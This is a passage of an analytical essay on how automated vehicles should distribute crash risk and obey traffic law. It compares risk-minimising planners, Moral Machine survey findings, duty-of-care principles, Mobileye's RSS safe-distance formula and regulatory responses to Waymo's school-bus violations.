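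Goodall's best-known objection to relying on this rule alone involves two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. If the car must hit one of them, it will always hit the one with the helmet, because he is more likely to survive. This may reduce the harm in each crash, but it makes riders who protect themselves the preferred targets. If riders noticed this, some might stop wearing helmets, and the total harm on the roads could rise.

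A designer can prevent this by leaving helmets out of the calculation. The Munich model does so by distinguishing only between protected and unprotected road users. The designer then accepts a less accurate estimate of harm to treat riders with and without helmets alike. The model still includes vehicle mass, however, so what people drive affects how the planner treats them.

Goodall also describes an automated car that has stopped at a crossing while a pedestrian walks in front of it. A distracted driver is approaching from behind at 30 mph. The automated car could move into the next lane, but the other car might then hit the pedestrian. A car that minimises total harm would stay where it is and be hit, even if the crash left its passenger paralysed in all four limbs, provided that its scale of harm ranks death as worse. Goodall expects most people to find this unacceptable, because the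 passenger did nothing wrong and the calculation ignores fault.

### Braking or swerving in version B

In version B of the pedestrian example, there is an oncoming car. Suppose it has two people in it and the automated car has one passenger. The probabilities here are invented. If the automated car brakes, it will certainly hit the pedestrian, but at a low speed that gives her a 10% chance of serious injury, so her risk is 0.10. If it swerves, she is safe, but it has a 20% chance of hitting the oncoming car. If they collide, each of the three occupants has a 20% chance of serious injury, so each has an overall risk of 0.04.

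The total risk is 0.10 for braking and 0.12 for swerving, so a planner that minimises total risk brakes. Given the same estimates, a planner that protects whoever is worst off compares the highest individual risk under each manoeuvre. This is 0.10 for braking and 0.04 for swerving, so it swerves.

Small errors can reverse the choice based on total risk. If the pedestrian's true risk is 0.13, swerving has the smaller total. Swerving also has the smaller total if the chance of hitting the oncoming car is 16%, because the three occupants' risks then add up to 0.096. The car may also be unable to detect how many people are in the oncoming vehicle. If it holds one person instead of two, the total for swerving falls to 0.08.

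In this example, the choice based on the worst-off person can withstand larger errors, but it can still be wrong. If the chance of hitting the oncoming car is 60%, perhaps because its driver does not react, each occupant's risk is 0.12 and braking becomes the better choice. Braking is also better if the pedestrian's risk is really 0.03.

Errors of this size are plausible because impact speed is very sensitive to braking. Suppose the brakes take 0.2 seconds to act and the pedestrian is 14 m ahead. A car that slows at 8 m/s² hits her at about 13 km/h, and one that slows at 7 m/s² hits her at about 22 km/h. A planner that slightly overestimates tyre grip could therefore badly underestimate her risk. A cautious designer might let the car leave its lane only when swerving is better by a clear margin, though somebody would have to decide how large that margin should be.

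### What surveys can settle

Measuring risk does not settle how to share it between people, so researchers have asked the public which rule it prefers. In 2016, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan published six online surveys about cars that would sacrifice their own passengers to save more people. In one survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants liked the idea of other people buying such cars, but for themselves they preferred cars that protect their passengers at all costs. They also disapproved of a law that would enforce the sacrifice. The researchers called this a social dilemma.

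Geisslinger and colleagues conclude that manufacturers have an incentive to shift risk from their customers to everyone else. Goodall adds that a preference for customers would be hard to prove because it could be hidden in complex software. A manufacturer might be unable to advertise this preference, but some models could still get a reputation for protecting their owners.

*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) describes the Moral Machine, an online experiment from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each participant judged 13 randomly selected scenarios in which a self-driving car had to kill one of two individuals or groups, some of which included pets. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age and sex, and whether they were crossing legally. The researchers collected almost 40 million decisions from 2.3 million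 participants in 233 countries and territories.

The chance that participants would spare somebody was 0.58 higher for people than for pets, 0.51 higher for the larger group and 0.49 higher for the young than for the old. It was 0.35 higher for people who obeyed the law and for people of high social status, but only 0.1 higher for pedestrians than for passengers. Participants in the group of mostly East Asian countries gave much less weight to youth than participants elsewhere.

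Bigman and Gray suspected that forcing people to choose between two victims had produced some of these preferences. Paulo and colleagues report a first study of 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Among participants offered only the two usual answers, 96.1% wanted cars to save children over elderly people. When participants could also ask for equal treatment, 77.3% did so and only 22.2% chose the children. The wording probably exaggerated this effect, because equal treatment was the only answer that did not mention killing. When 843 Americans were given better wording, 61.1% chose equal treatment and 38.8% chose the children. The preference for saving more lives was much more robust, and 81.6% still chose it when the better-worded third option was available.

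The Moral Machine's researchers replied that they had let 585,531 participants correct their results with a slider, and that the strong preferences had survived. Paulo and colleagues think people may have been reluctant to contradict their earlier answers. They also point out that "equal" could mean ignoring personal features or choosing at random. A random choice would kill the larger group about half the time, which almost nobody seems to want. Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, likewise argue that it is unclear what participants mean by equal treatment.

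The philosopher John Harris rejects using public preferences to set rules for automated vehicles. He compares it to finding out whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer. Paulo and colleagues reply that democratic lawmaking regularly draws on public preferences, and that philosophers' intuitions have not proved more reliable than other people's. They accept, though, that if 70% of a population were elderly and voted for cars to spare the elderly, the size of the majority would not make the rule fair to the young. Constitutional rights also restrict what a majority can turn into law.

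Surveys seem useful for finding out which rules people would accept and where regulators should expect resistance. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that public acceptance matters morally because automated vehicles can only deliver their promised benefits if people use them. They also warn that software that copies popular opinion will also copy its prejudices. The Moral Machine is limited in a more practical way, because its participants chose between certain deaths and their answers do not show how they would weigh one risk of 0.10 against three risks of 0.04.

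### Personal characteristics and types of road user

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving prohibited "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)", as quoted by Evans and colleagues. This rules out acting on one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine, which was to spare the young. In their view, the ban leaves little more than circumstantial categories, such as cyclist and pedestrian. The commission allowed risks to be balanced but objected to sacrificing people who had no part in creating the danger.

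The European Commission's expert group, which issued 20 recommendations in 2020, focused mainly on a person's exposure in traffic. It treated dilemmas as an extreme case of ordinary risk management and wanted several shared ethical principles to guide how vehicles distribute risk. Geisslinger and colleagues report that it also demanded that pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users get protection similar to everyone else's. A car cannot provide this without telling a cyclist from a van, so the group's demand requires cars to distinguish between types of road user.

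Leaving out age also makes the harm estimate less accurate. An 80-year-old is more likely than a 20-year-old to be seriously injured at the same impact speed. A planner that used this fact to minimise harm would keep further away from older people, whereas one that followed the preferences in the Moral Machine survey would protect them less. The ban on personal features rules out both approaches, although many older pedestrians might welcome the first.

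### Five principles in one planner

Geisslinger and colleagues designed their planner to follow the European recommendations, and believed it was the first ethical planner to do so across many kinds of traffic. It generates many possible paths, calculates the risk each path poses to every road user, and sorts the paths into four levels of validity. It then picks the path with the lowest cost from the highest level that contains any paths.

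One of its five principles, a maximum acceptable risk, applies at the sorting stage. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the maximum and staying behind would not, the car stays behind, however much time it loses. If every path exceeds the maximum, the planner ignores comfort and travel time and compares them by risk alone. Geisslinger and colleagues do not propose a value for the maximum. They note that speed limits already set one implicitly, and they leave it to society to decide how much risk to accept in exchange for mobility.

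The other four principles are terms in the cost of risk:

J_risk = w_B · J_B + w_E · J_E + w_M · J_M − w_B · J_R

- J_B is the average risk across all road users, so a low value means a low total. Geisslinger and colleagues call this the Bayes principle.
- J_E is the average difference between the risks of any two road users. It is zero when everyone's risk is equal.
- J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, whatever its probability, raised to a power γ of at least 1. It comes from the philosopher John Rawls's idea of giving priority to the worst-off. The exponent makes the term smaller, since the term ignores the fact that most collisions are unlikely.
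- J_R reduces the weight on the risk of people who are responsible for the danger. It multiplies each person's risk by a responsibility value between 0 and just under 1, and adds up the results.

The planner calculates everywhere a road user could legally reach and uses this to assign responsibility for breaking traffic rules. If a cyclist could only be at the point of collision by running a red light, he bears some responsibility for it. The planner always gives motor vehicles a small responsibility value because of their mass. A driver who runs into the car in front also bears responsibility, because he had more options for avoiding the crash.

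The responsibility value stays below 1 so that the planner always gives some weight to the responsible person's risk. This safeguard works only if the planner divides J_R by the number of road users, as it does with J_B, but the printed formula for J_R omits that step. Without the division, if four people are involved and one has a responsibility value of 0.5, the cost falls as that person's risk rises.

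Applied to the four people in version B, with the same invented figures, the measures disagree:

| Measure | Braking | Swerving | Better manoeuvre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average risk (J_B) | 0.025 | 0.030 | Braking |
| Average difference in risk (J_E) | 0.05 | 0.02 | Swerving |
| Highest individual risk | 0.10 | 0.04 | Swerving |
| Greatest harm in a collision (J_M, with γ = 1) | 0.10 | 0.20 | Braking |

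Two ways of protecting the worst-off favour different manoeuvres here. The pedestrian has the highest risk, but the car occupants would suffer the greater harm if the cars collided, and J_M does not account for the 80% chance that they will not collide.

Suppose all the weights are 1 and nobody bears any responsibility. With γ = 2, braking scores 0.085 and swerving 0.090, so the car chooses the lower score and brakes. With γ = 3, braking scores 0.076 and swerving 0.058, so it swerves. The choice of γ, an exponent introduced to keep one term in proportion, therefore determines who faces the danger. The planner also counts road users rather than occupants. If each car counts once, the total risk of swerving is 0.08, less than the pedestrian's 0.10, so even the Bayes principle now favours swerving.

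### Results from 2,000 scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from the United States, Europe and China. Some scenarios came from recordings of real traffic, and others were built by hand to be dangerous. They compared the ethical planner, which weighted its principles equally, with a selfish planner, which minimised only the automated vehicle's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. The tests left out responsibility because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and could not react to the car.

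Most risks were close to zero, so the comparison focused on the 100 highest for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk reduced it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner exposed its own vehicle to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, but exposed other road users to much less, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Their risk fell by more than the automated vehicle's rose, but it was still higher than the vehicle's because a collision would hurt them more.

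The simulated crashes gave weaker support, because total harm to road users outside the automated vehicle was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. They may be right, but the ethical planner's clearest advantage is in risks that it estimated itself and was designed to reduce. The tests show that the weights change how the planner distributes risk in simulation, but not that pedestrians would suffer fewer injuries on real roads.

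According to a published comment reported by Tolksdorf and colleagues, the planner takes some established ethical principles out of context, and the principles may directly oppose each other in certain scenarios. Version B is an example of such a conflict. Conflict is not a sufficient reason to reject the planner, since the European group wanted several principles because each one can give poor results by itself. But when the principles disagree, the outcome depends on their weights. Choosing those weights is an ethical decision, which Geisslinger and colleagues leave to future user studies and a social consensus.

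### Whose estimate of the risk

Tolksdorf and colleagues raise a different objection. Earlier planners calculate risk only from the information available to the automated vehicle, although other road users may have less. Suppose the automated car overtakes a slower vehicle through its blind spot and cuts in ahead. The automated car has measured the gap and calculated that the manoeuvre is safe, but the other driver did not see it coming and faces a much less predictable situation.

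Their planner therefore estimates the risk of each possible collision from the automated vehicle's perspective and again from the other road user's. An egoistic setting minimises only the vehicle's own risk, an altruistic setting only the others' risks, and a collective setting the average of the two. They simulated 683 scenarios, 547 of them at T-junctions, and ran each one seven times to cover the three settings and different levels of uncertainty among the other road users.

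Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective setting reduced the other road users' individual risk costs by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the automated vehicle's own by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic setting had the worst overall result because it put so much risk on the automated vehicle. Considering other people did not always make the vehicle drive more cautiously. In one merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its path well, but slowed down and took a larger gap behind them when they could not.

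The automated vehicle has to estimate what other drivers expect. Models for this barely exist, and Tolksdorf and colleagues set the levels of uncertainty by hand. In their tests, the other vehicles did not react to the automated one, and the reported improvement is in the same kind of measure that the planner was minimising. Tolksdorf and colleagues also claim that the Munich planner ignores every difference between two parties' risks. This seems too strong, because the planner's harm formula gives a pedestrian and a car very different values for the same collision. Their criticism of how it handles uncertainty is better supported, because the Munich planner estimates uncertainty only from the automated vehicle's side.

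### Claims that do not add up

Evans and colleagues propose ethical valence theory, which avoids adding one person's risk to another's. Under this theory, every road user has a claim not to be harmed by the vehicle, and the claim is stronger if the likely injury is worse. Each person also has a valence, a degree of priority that depends on categories chosen by the designers. The vehicle satisfies as many claims as it can in proportion to their strength, and when claims conflict, it acts on the strongest one.

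The theory allows some loyalty to the passenger. Evans and colleagues suggest that people expect their own car to look after them, much as if it were acting on their behalf, but count this expectation as only one consideration among several. They do not say which categories should affect a valence. In principle it could reflect age or profession, although rules like the German commission's would exclude most such features. Because the theory is meant to accommodate different moral positions, designers still have to make the hardest choice, as they do when setting the Munich planner's weights.

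If risk measures the strength of each claim in version B and everyone has the same valence, the pedestrian's claim of 0.10 is stronger than any occupant's claim of 0.04, so the car swerves. A high enough valence for its own passenger would make it brake instead. With equal valences, the number of people in the oncoming vehicle makes no difference. If that vehicle were a bus with 40 passengers, each at a risk of 0.04, the car would still swerve, even though the expected number of serious injuries would be about 1.6 on the bus if it swerved and 0.1 for the pedestrian if it braked.

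## Duty of care and traffic law as design requirements

To choose between braking and swerving in version B, a risk-based planner has to estimate how likely each person is to be injured. D'Amato and colleagues think an automated vehicle doesn't need this estimate, because American law already establishes the vehicle's duties to the pedestrian and to the people in the oncoming car.

### Driving as a social contract

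One argument starts from the idea that driving is a social contract. Road users accept some risk from one another, and in return they owe one another reasonable care, an obligation lawyers call the duty of care.

They claim that the law already contains the terms of this contract. The Uniform Vehicle Code sets rules on lanes, following distance and speed, and it requires drivers to take due care towards pedestrians whatever its other provisions allow. Court decisions, jury instructions and general legal defences supply much of the rest. Legislators and judges have worked on these terms for as long as people have driven cars, so on this view an engineer who follows the terms also meets the vehicle's ethical obligations.

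The final premise is that the vehicle owes its duty to each road user separately. It may not breach its duty to one person in order to get a better outcome for another person or for society. D'Amato and colleagues cite Thomson's paper on the trolley problem, which concluded that saving more people does not justify violating someone's rights.

The second premise needs the most defending, because the law sets a minimum for human drivers and ethics usually requires more than that. The proposed answer is that, under a social contract, a driver's only ethical requirement is to follow the duties that the law defines. A reader who rejects that theory could still accept the design, but only as a way of making the vehicle lawful and predictable.

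### Four principles and the necessity defence

D'Amato and colleagues turn the argument into four principles:

- **Principle 0:** The vehicle keeps a strict duty of care to every road user and never breaches the duty it owes to one of them to resolve a conflict with another.
- **Principle 1:** The vehicle sets aside a traffic rule when this is necessary to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it, obeying the rule would lead to greater harm, and the manoeuvre breaches no duty to anyone else.
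- **Principle 2A:** Where a traffic rule is explicit and Principle 1 does not apply, the vehicle obeys the rule.
- **Principle 2B:** Where a rule calls for judgement, the vehicle chooses manoeuvres that help it or others to get along the road, as long as they create no unreasonable risk.

Principle 1 comes from the necessity defence, in which a defendant admits to breaking the law but argues that there was no reasonable alternative. Florida's jury instructions list six conditions. The defendant must reasonably have believed that there was a danger that he had not intentionally caused. The danger must have threatened significant harm to someone, and the harm must have been real and imminent. He must have committed the offence to avoid the harm, and must have had no other reasonable way to avoid it. The harm he avoided must also outweigh the harm he caused. In a Californian case about reckless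 driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that nobody need "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code".

Other parts of the law support this. Under California's jury instructions, a driver must swerve as well as brake if that would be a reasonable way to avoid a collision. The highest criminal court in Texas held that leaving a lane is not an offence if it is a prudent way to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from the bike lane.

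In version A, crossing the double yellow line fits these conditions well. The pedestrian is in immediate danger, braking alone cannot save her, and the swerve harms nobody. The case would be weaker if a bend hid the oncoming lane, because the vehicle could not assess what harm the swerve might cause. D'Amato and colleagues say a court could treat a move into a hidden area as negligent. They also consider a vehicle that caused the danger itself. Its maker might lose the defence in court, but the vehicle should still avoid hurting someone.

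The necessity defence does not support all of Principle 0, however. Florida's last condition compares two harms, which suggests that the law sometimes lets a person cause a smaller harm to prevent a larger one. D'Amato and colleagues replace this comparison with a check for any collision, whatever its severity. Their strict reading makes the rule much easier to program, but it goes further than the defence itself.

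### Three envelopes and the order of relaxation

To put the principles into a planner, D'Amato and colleagues draw three nested safety envelopes around the vehicle. Each can grow or shrink with speed, weather and the type of road user nearby.

The ride comfort envelope is the outermost one. If another road user comes inside it, the vehicle may have to brake or steer hard enough to make its passengers uncomfortable. A manufacturer can set the envelope's size to suit its brand.

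The duty of care envelope lies inside this one and marks the smallest distance that still counts as reasonable care. Its size depends on traffic law, on what other people can reasonably be expected to do, and on the vehicle's maximum manoeuvring capability on the current road surface. The collision envelope is the innermost and consists of the vehicle's outline plus a small buffer for sensor errors. If the planner predicts that someone will enter it, a collision is imminent and Principle 1 applies.

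The planner starts by looking for a path that meets every requirement. If it finds none, it gives up requirements in a fixed order:

1. It gives up comfort, but keeps its duty of care to everyone and obeys traffic law.
2. It lets the person or object causing the problem, which D'Amato and colleagues call the imminent hazard, come inside the duty of care envelope. It still obeys traffic law and restores the gap within a reasonable time.
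3. If it predicts a collision, it may break traffic law to avoid it, as long as the manoeuvre ends lawfully or in a safe state.
4. If it still cannot avoid the collision, it uses all its braking and steering to make the impact less severe.

The planner may never bring anyone else into the duty of care envelope. This is a hard constraint with no slack variable. The planner checks for breaches along its driving corridor, the stretch of road it intends to use. A truck following too closely therefore does not seem to count against braking hard, although it would for a planner that minimises total harm.

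In version A, the planner reaches the third step. The automated vehicle crosses the line, passes the pedestrian and returns to its lane. In version B, the same swerve would bring the oncoming car into the duty of care envelope, so the planner goes on to the fourth step. The automated vehicle brakes as hard as it can and steers within its lane if that helps, but still hits the pedestrian.

The planner's choice doesn't depend on the number of people in the oncoming car or the 20% chance of hitting it, so the planner doesn't need the estimates that made the other planners' choices so fragile. It still has to predict whether the oncoming car would enter the envelope, which depends on how large the designers have made the envelope.

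### A formula for the safe distance

The best-known attempt to quantify reasonable care is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driving-technology company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents it as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care. Its five underlying rules are that a car should not hit anyone from behind, should not cut in recklessly, should treat right of way as something others give, should be careful where it cannot see well, and must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

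For the first rule, they calculate the shortest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

d = v_r · ρ + ½ · a · ρ² + (v_r + a · ρ)² / (2 · b_r) − v_f² / (2 · b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula gives the gap needed in the worst case, where the rear car accelerates at a during that time and then brakes at its minimum rate, b_r, while the front car brakes at its maximum rate, b_f. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

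Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car takes 1 second to respond, during which it may accelerate at 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s². The safe gap is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m.

Mobileye contrasts the formula with the two-second rule that human drivers use, which gives a gap of 40 m at this speed. Under the same worst-case assumptions, a car following at 40 m would hit the car in front at about 41 km/h.

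The result is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Safe gap at 20 m/s |
| --- | --- |
| As above | 56.5 m |
| Response time of 0.5 s | 40.4 m |
| Rear car also brakes at 8 m/s² | 26.3 m |
| Rear car manages only 3 m/s² | 76.7 m |
| Front car stops instantly | 81.5 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that follows the rule never hits the car ahead. If a safe gap shrinks, it is still just long enough when it stops being safe for the car to respond, brake and stop in time. The car must start responding at that moment, so it either regains a safe gap or stops without a collision. The same reasoning applies each time the gap shrinks, so the proof covers the whole journey.

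The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than the formula assumes. Designers could prevent this by assuming extreme braking, but the car would then have to treat every moving vehicle ahead as if it could stop instantly, with the result shown in the last row of the table. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the formula's values. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) found that allowing for worst-case variation in vehicles and roads can greatly restrict where an RSS car may drive, and that in some situations the car cannot guarantee safety. Conditions that change during hard braking, such as a dry road that turns icy, are especially difficult.

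D'Amato and colleagues accept that an RSS gap satisfies the duty of care, but consider it much larger than the law requires. Too large an envelope can also remove an escape route. Suppose that in the pedestrian example the oncoming car is 120 m away when she steps out, both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, and the whole swerve takes 3 seconds. The cars move 83 m closer in that time, so 37 m remain when the automated car is back in its lane. An envelope that extends 30 m ahead allows the swerve, but one that extends 50 m forces the car to stay in its lane and hit the pedestrian, although the swerve would have harmed nobody. Enlarging an envelope to protect one person may therefore reduce the protection of another.

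### From a cost to a binding rule

Gerdes's position on traffic law has changed. In 2016, he and Thornton suggested treating traffic law as a cost. In 2022, he and his Ford co-authors argued that balancing the traffic code against other considerations ignores the guidance in the rest of the law. Under their approach, the vehicle must follow explicit traffic rules unless a collision is imminent.

Under Principle 2B, whether the car passes the double-parked van depends on the wording of the law, not on the size of a penalty. Where the traffic code allows drivers to cross the line to avoid an "obstruction", the software may treat a double-parked van as one and pass when this is reasonably safe. Where the code has no such exception, the car waits, and its maker can ask the regulator to change the rule.

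The outcome in version B has changed even more. Under the three rules of 2016, the automated vehicle swerved into the oncoming car, but now it stays in its lane. Gerdes asked Stanford HAI why an automated vehicle should avoid a bicycle by hitting a car whose driver was obeying the law.

According to the interview, the later view came from a project that began with the question of whether Ford's policy of always following the law applied to automated driving. Ford therefore has an obvious interest in finding that law and ethics agree. But Gerdes also gives a reason for the view that does not depend on Ford. People need a way to hold automated vehicles to account, and obedience to traffic law provides one. If a city lowers the limit outside a school from 50 to 30 km/h, a law-abiding fleet slows down as soon as its software has the new limit, whereas a fleet that copies other drivers slows down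 only when they do.

### The case for driving as people do

Some developers favour what Gerdes calls naturalistic driving, in which an automated vehicle speeds if the people around it are speeding. The best argument for it is that a car that breaks the shared expectations of traffic can be dangerous even when it obeys the law. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), the safety engineer Koopman and the law professor Widen imagine a robotaxi fleet that other drivers hit from behind twice as often as they hit human-driven cars. The driver behind is legally at fault every time, but the extra crashes still happen. Koopman and Widen therefore want safety statistics to include crashes that were not the automated vehicle's fault.

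Mobileye holds that the informal rules of the road matter as much as the formal ones. Its *Driving Policy* claims that drivers in Massachusetts and California negotiate quite differently under identical formal rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car that changes lane only if nobody else would have to adjust. In heavy traffic, it would hardly ever find a gap and would hold everyone up.

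Much of this is compatible with strict compliance. Traffic codes leave room for judgement about how firmly to merge, and under Principle 2B the vehicle should use that room. The disagreement is over explicit rules such as speed limits and stop signs. Koopman and Widen side with Gerdes, arguing that manufacturers who find a traffic law too restrictive should lobby to change it instead of flouting it. They point out that Tesla recalled cars that did not come to a complete halt at stop signs. The European Commission's expert group was more permissive, and suggested both revising traffic rules and setting policies for when a vehicle may depart from them.

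D'Amato and colleagues admit that their strictly compliant vehicle will sometimes make slower progress than a human driver would. This seems acceptable in exchange for explicit rules, because a manufacturer that chooses which laws to follow is making public policy without any public say. The argument is weaker where a legislature ignores requests to fix a bad rule, and the proposed "dialogue with regulators" includes no remedy for that.

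### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. The rule is very explicit, but Waymo's robotaxis have repeatedly broken it.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025 after an incident in Atlanta. According to NHTSA, a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel drove round a stopped bus, passing close to children getting off and then passing the stop arm. The agency noted that the fleet was covering about two million miles a week and concluded that similar incidents had probably happened before.

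There were also violations in Texas. By January 2026, the Austin school district had recorded 23 and Atlanta's schools nine, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). A lawyer for the Austin district wrote that in one case there, a student was still in the road.

Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because of a defect in how they responded to school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus would set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or folded away its stop arm. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* attributes this to Waymo having designed the cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. While waiting for a bus, a car could classify itself as being in the way and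 move on.

The four principles are meant to settle conflicts like this one. Keeping out of a bus's way is a mobility goal, which matters under Principle 2B only where the law leaves room for judgement. The rule about stopped school buses does not allow for judgement, so Principle 2A should have kept the cars still. The tyres had plenty of grip, and there was no imminent collision to justify breaking the rule.

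Getting the priorities right would not have prevented every violation, however, because even a car designed to obey the law needs correct information about which law applies at that moment. On a clear, dry morning in January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) bases this account on preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board, which also counted five other vehicles passing the same bus. Their behaviour is a reason not to design automated vehicles to copy local drivers.

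Waymo refused Austin's request to stop operating around schools at the start and end of the school day. It said there had been no collisions. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) quotes the company's claim that its record around school buses is "superior to human drivers".

Even if that is true, Koopman and Widen would not accept it as a defence. Two years earlier, they imagined automated vehicles that halve road deaths but whose only victims are children getting on or off school buses, and they doubted that society would accept this. Courts do not excuse a driver for running a red light just because he has a good record, and Koopman and Widen see no reason to treat a computer differently.

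In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether Waymo's software recall had fixed the defect, because most of the reported incidents came after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

### Citing a car that has no driver

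D'Amato and colleagues write that their approach needs no new laws. That may be true of the rules for how a vehicle should behave, but existing laws have not always let police enforce them. In 2025, police in San Bruno, California, watched a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket, because the state issued tickets for moving violations only to licensed human drivers.

Since 1 July 2026, Californian police have been able to issue a "notice of AV noncompliance" to an automated vehicle's manufacturer. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) reviews each notice and decides what the company must correct. If the company cannot correct the problem, or the violations continue, the DMV can restrict or suspend its permit (Los Angeles Times, *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*, 2026). The DMV can also limit the company's fleet size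 and the speeds, locations and weather in which its vehicles operate.

This suits automated vehicles better than an ordinary ticket, which punishes one driver for one act, because the same software error can recur in every car that runs the program. But state senator Dave Cortese told CBS News, in *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*, that the rules might not change how the companies operate much in the short term.

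California has kept adding to its powers. In October 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reported a new penalty for blocking emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. The next month, the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after recent incidents and called its vehicles an "imminent hazard", according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026).

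### Harms that the principles leave unprevented

A strict duty to each person can lead to terrible results. Suppose five children run into the road, and the automated vehicle can miss them only by swerving and scraping an oncoming car, which would bruise its driver. Principle 0 forbids the swerve. It even forbids a swerve that would touch nobody but would briefly bring the oncoming car inside the duty of care envelope. Few people would want a human driver to avoid swerving in that situation.

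D'Amato and colleagues concede that their principles do not guarantee the best outcome. Gerdes replies that a car cannot know the outcomes well enough to choose between them. His argument works well for version B, where small errors change the answer, but less well for the five children, because a planner could make large errors and still be right that a scrape is the better outcome.

Another reply is that people who follow the rules should have nothing to fear from an automated vehicle. Gerdes told Stanford HAI that the vehicle should resolve a conflict with the person who created it, without involving anyone else. But the person in front of the car may have done nothing wrong. A careless driver may have opened a door and knocked a cyclist into the lane, or the automated vehicle may have made the mistake itself. Since the principles give the same answer in these cases, their justification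 must be that nobody may use an uninvolved person as a means of saving others, rather than that the person in front of the car is to blame.

Koopman and Widen reach a similar rule more tentatively. In their example, once the software expects to harm somebody, it must not choose a manoeuvre that harms anyone who was not already in danger. The car must not swerve away from a tree if it would then hit a pedestrian, even if hitting the tree will badly injure several occupants. They think this rule is probably not optimal but is defensible until people agree on something better, and they expect such cases to be a very small share of crashes. Their version is also milder, because it prohibits harming a bystander but not coming too close to one. Adopting that limit in emergencies would prevent some of the worst results without requiring the car to compare people's injuries.

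### Different states, different answers

An appeals court's decision on traffic law binds only its own state. Texas has written the necessity defence into its criminal code, while other states have developed it through court cases. These differences are manageable because software can load a new set of rules at a state border.

Gaps in the law are harder to deal with. Few traffic offences reach an appeals court, so many rules have no authoritative interpretation. The rulings that do exist can surprise an engineer. Florida law presumes that the rear driver is negligent in a rear-end collision, but its courts accept several excuses, such as a sudden lane change by the car in front. Yet when a Florida driver parked more than 12 inches from the kerb, a court applied the limit literally and held that exceeding it justified a police stop. An engineer could not have guessed from the wording which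 of these rules the courts would relax. The claim that existing law is complete enough for motion planning therefore seems too strong, although the law covers the pedestrian example well.

### What counts as reasonable

The vagueness of "reasonable" affects the whole approach. In a July 2023 talk, *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, Gerdes argued that society has already answered "How safe is safe enough?" through the duties it places on human drivers. He proposed making the duty of care the top-level safety goal, using a simple model to translate it into engineering terms while leaving developers some freedom. That freedom can matter a lot, since defensible assumptions in the RSS table give gaps from 26 to 77 m at the same speed.

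It is also unclear what a planner may reasonably assume other people will do. Koopman and Widen describe a case inspired by a real robotaxi crash. An automated vehicle is about to turn left at night across the path of a speeding car. The car is in a turn-only lane, so the software predicts that it will slow down and turn. Instead, the car goes straight on, the automated vehicle stops in its path, and the crash injures several people. The prediction relied on the other driver obeying the law, whereas a careful driver would have waited to see what the car did. The envelope was large enough if "reasonable" means lawful, but too small if it includes the mistakes that people often make. The second meaning is safer and closer to how people learn to drive defensively.

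*A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2023) proposes making the duty of care more definite by asking, after each crash, what an attentive and unimpaired human driver would have done. The vehicle's maker would be liable only if the vehicle reduced the risk less well than that driver would have. Good safety statistics for the whole fleet would not affect liability in a particular case.

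Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies a similar standard before vehicles reach the road. The government's safety principles under the Act must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard is higher than the average for human drivers, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. It applies to how authorised vehicles drive in general, so a vehicle's driving could meet it and still be negligent in a particular crash.

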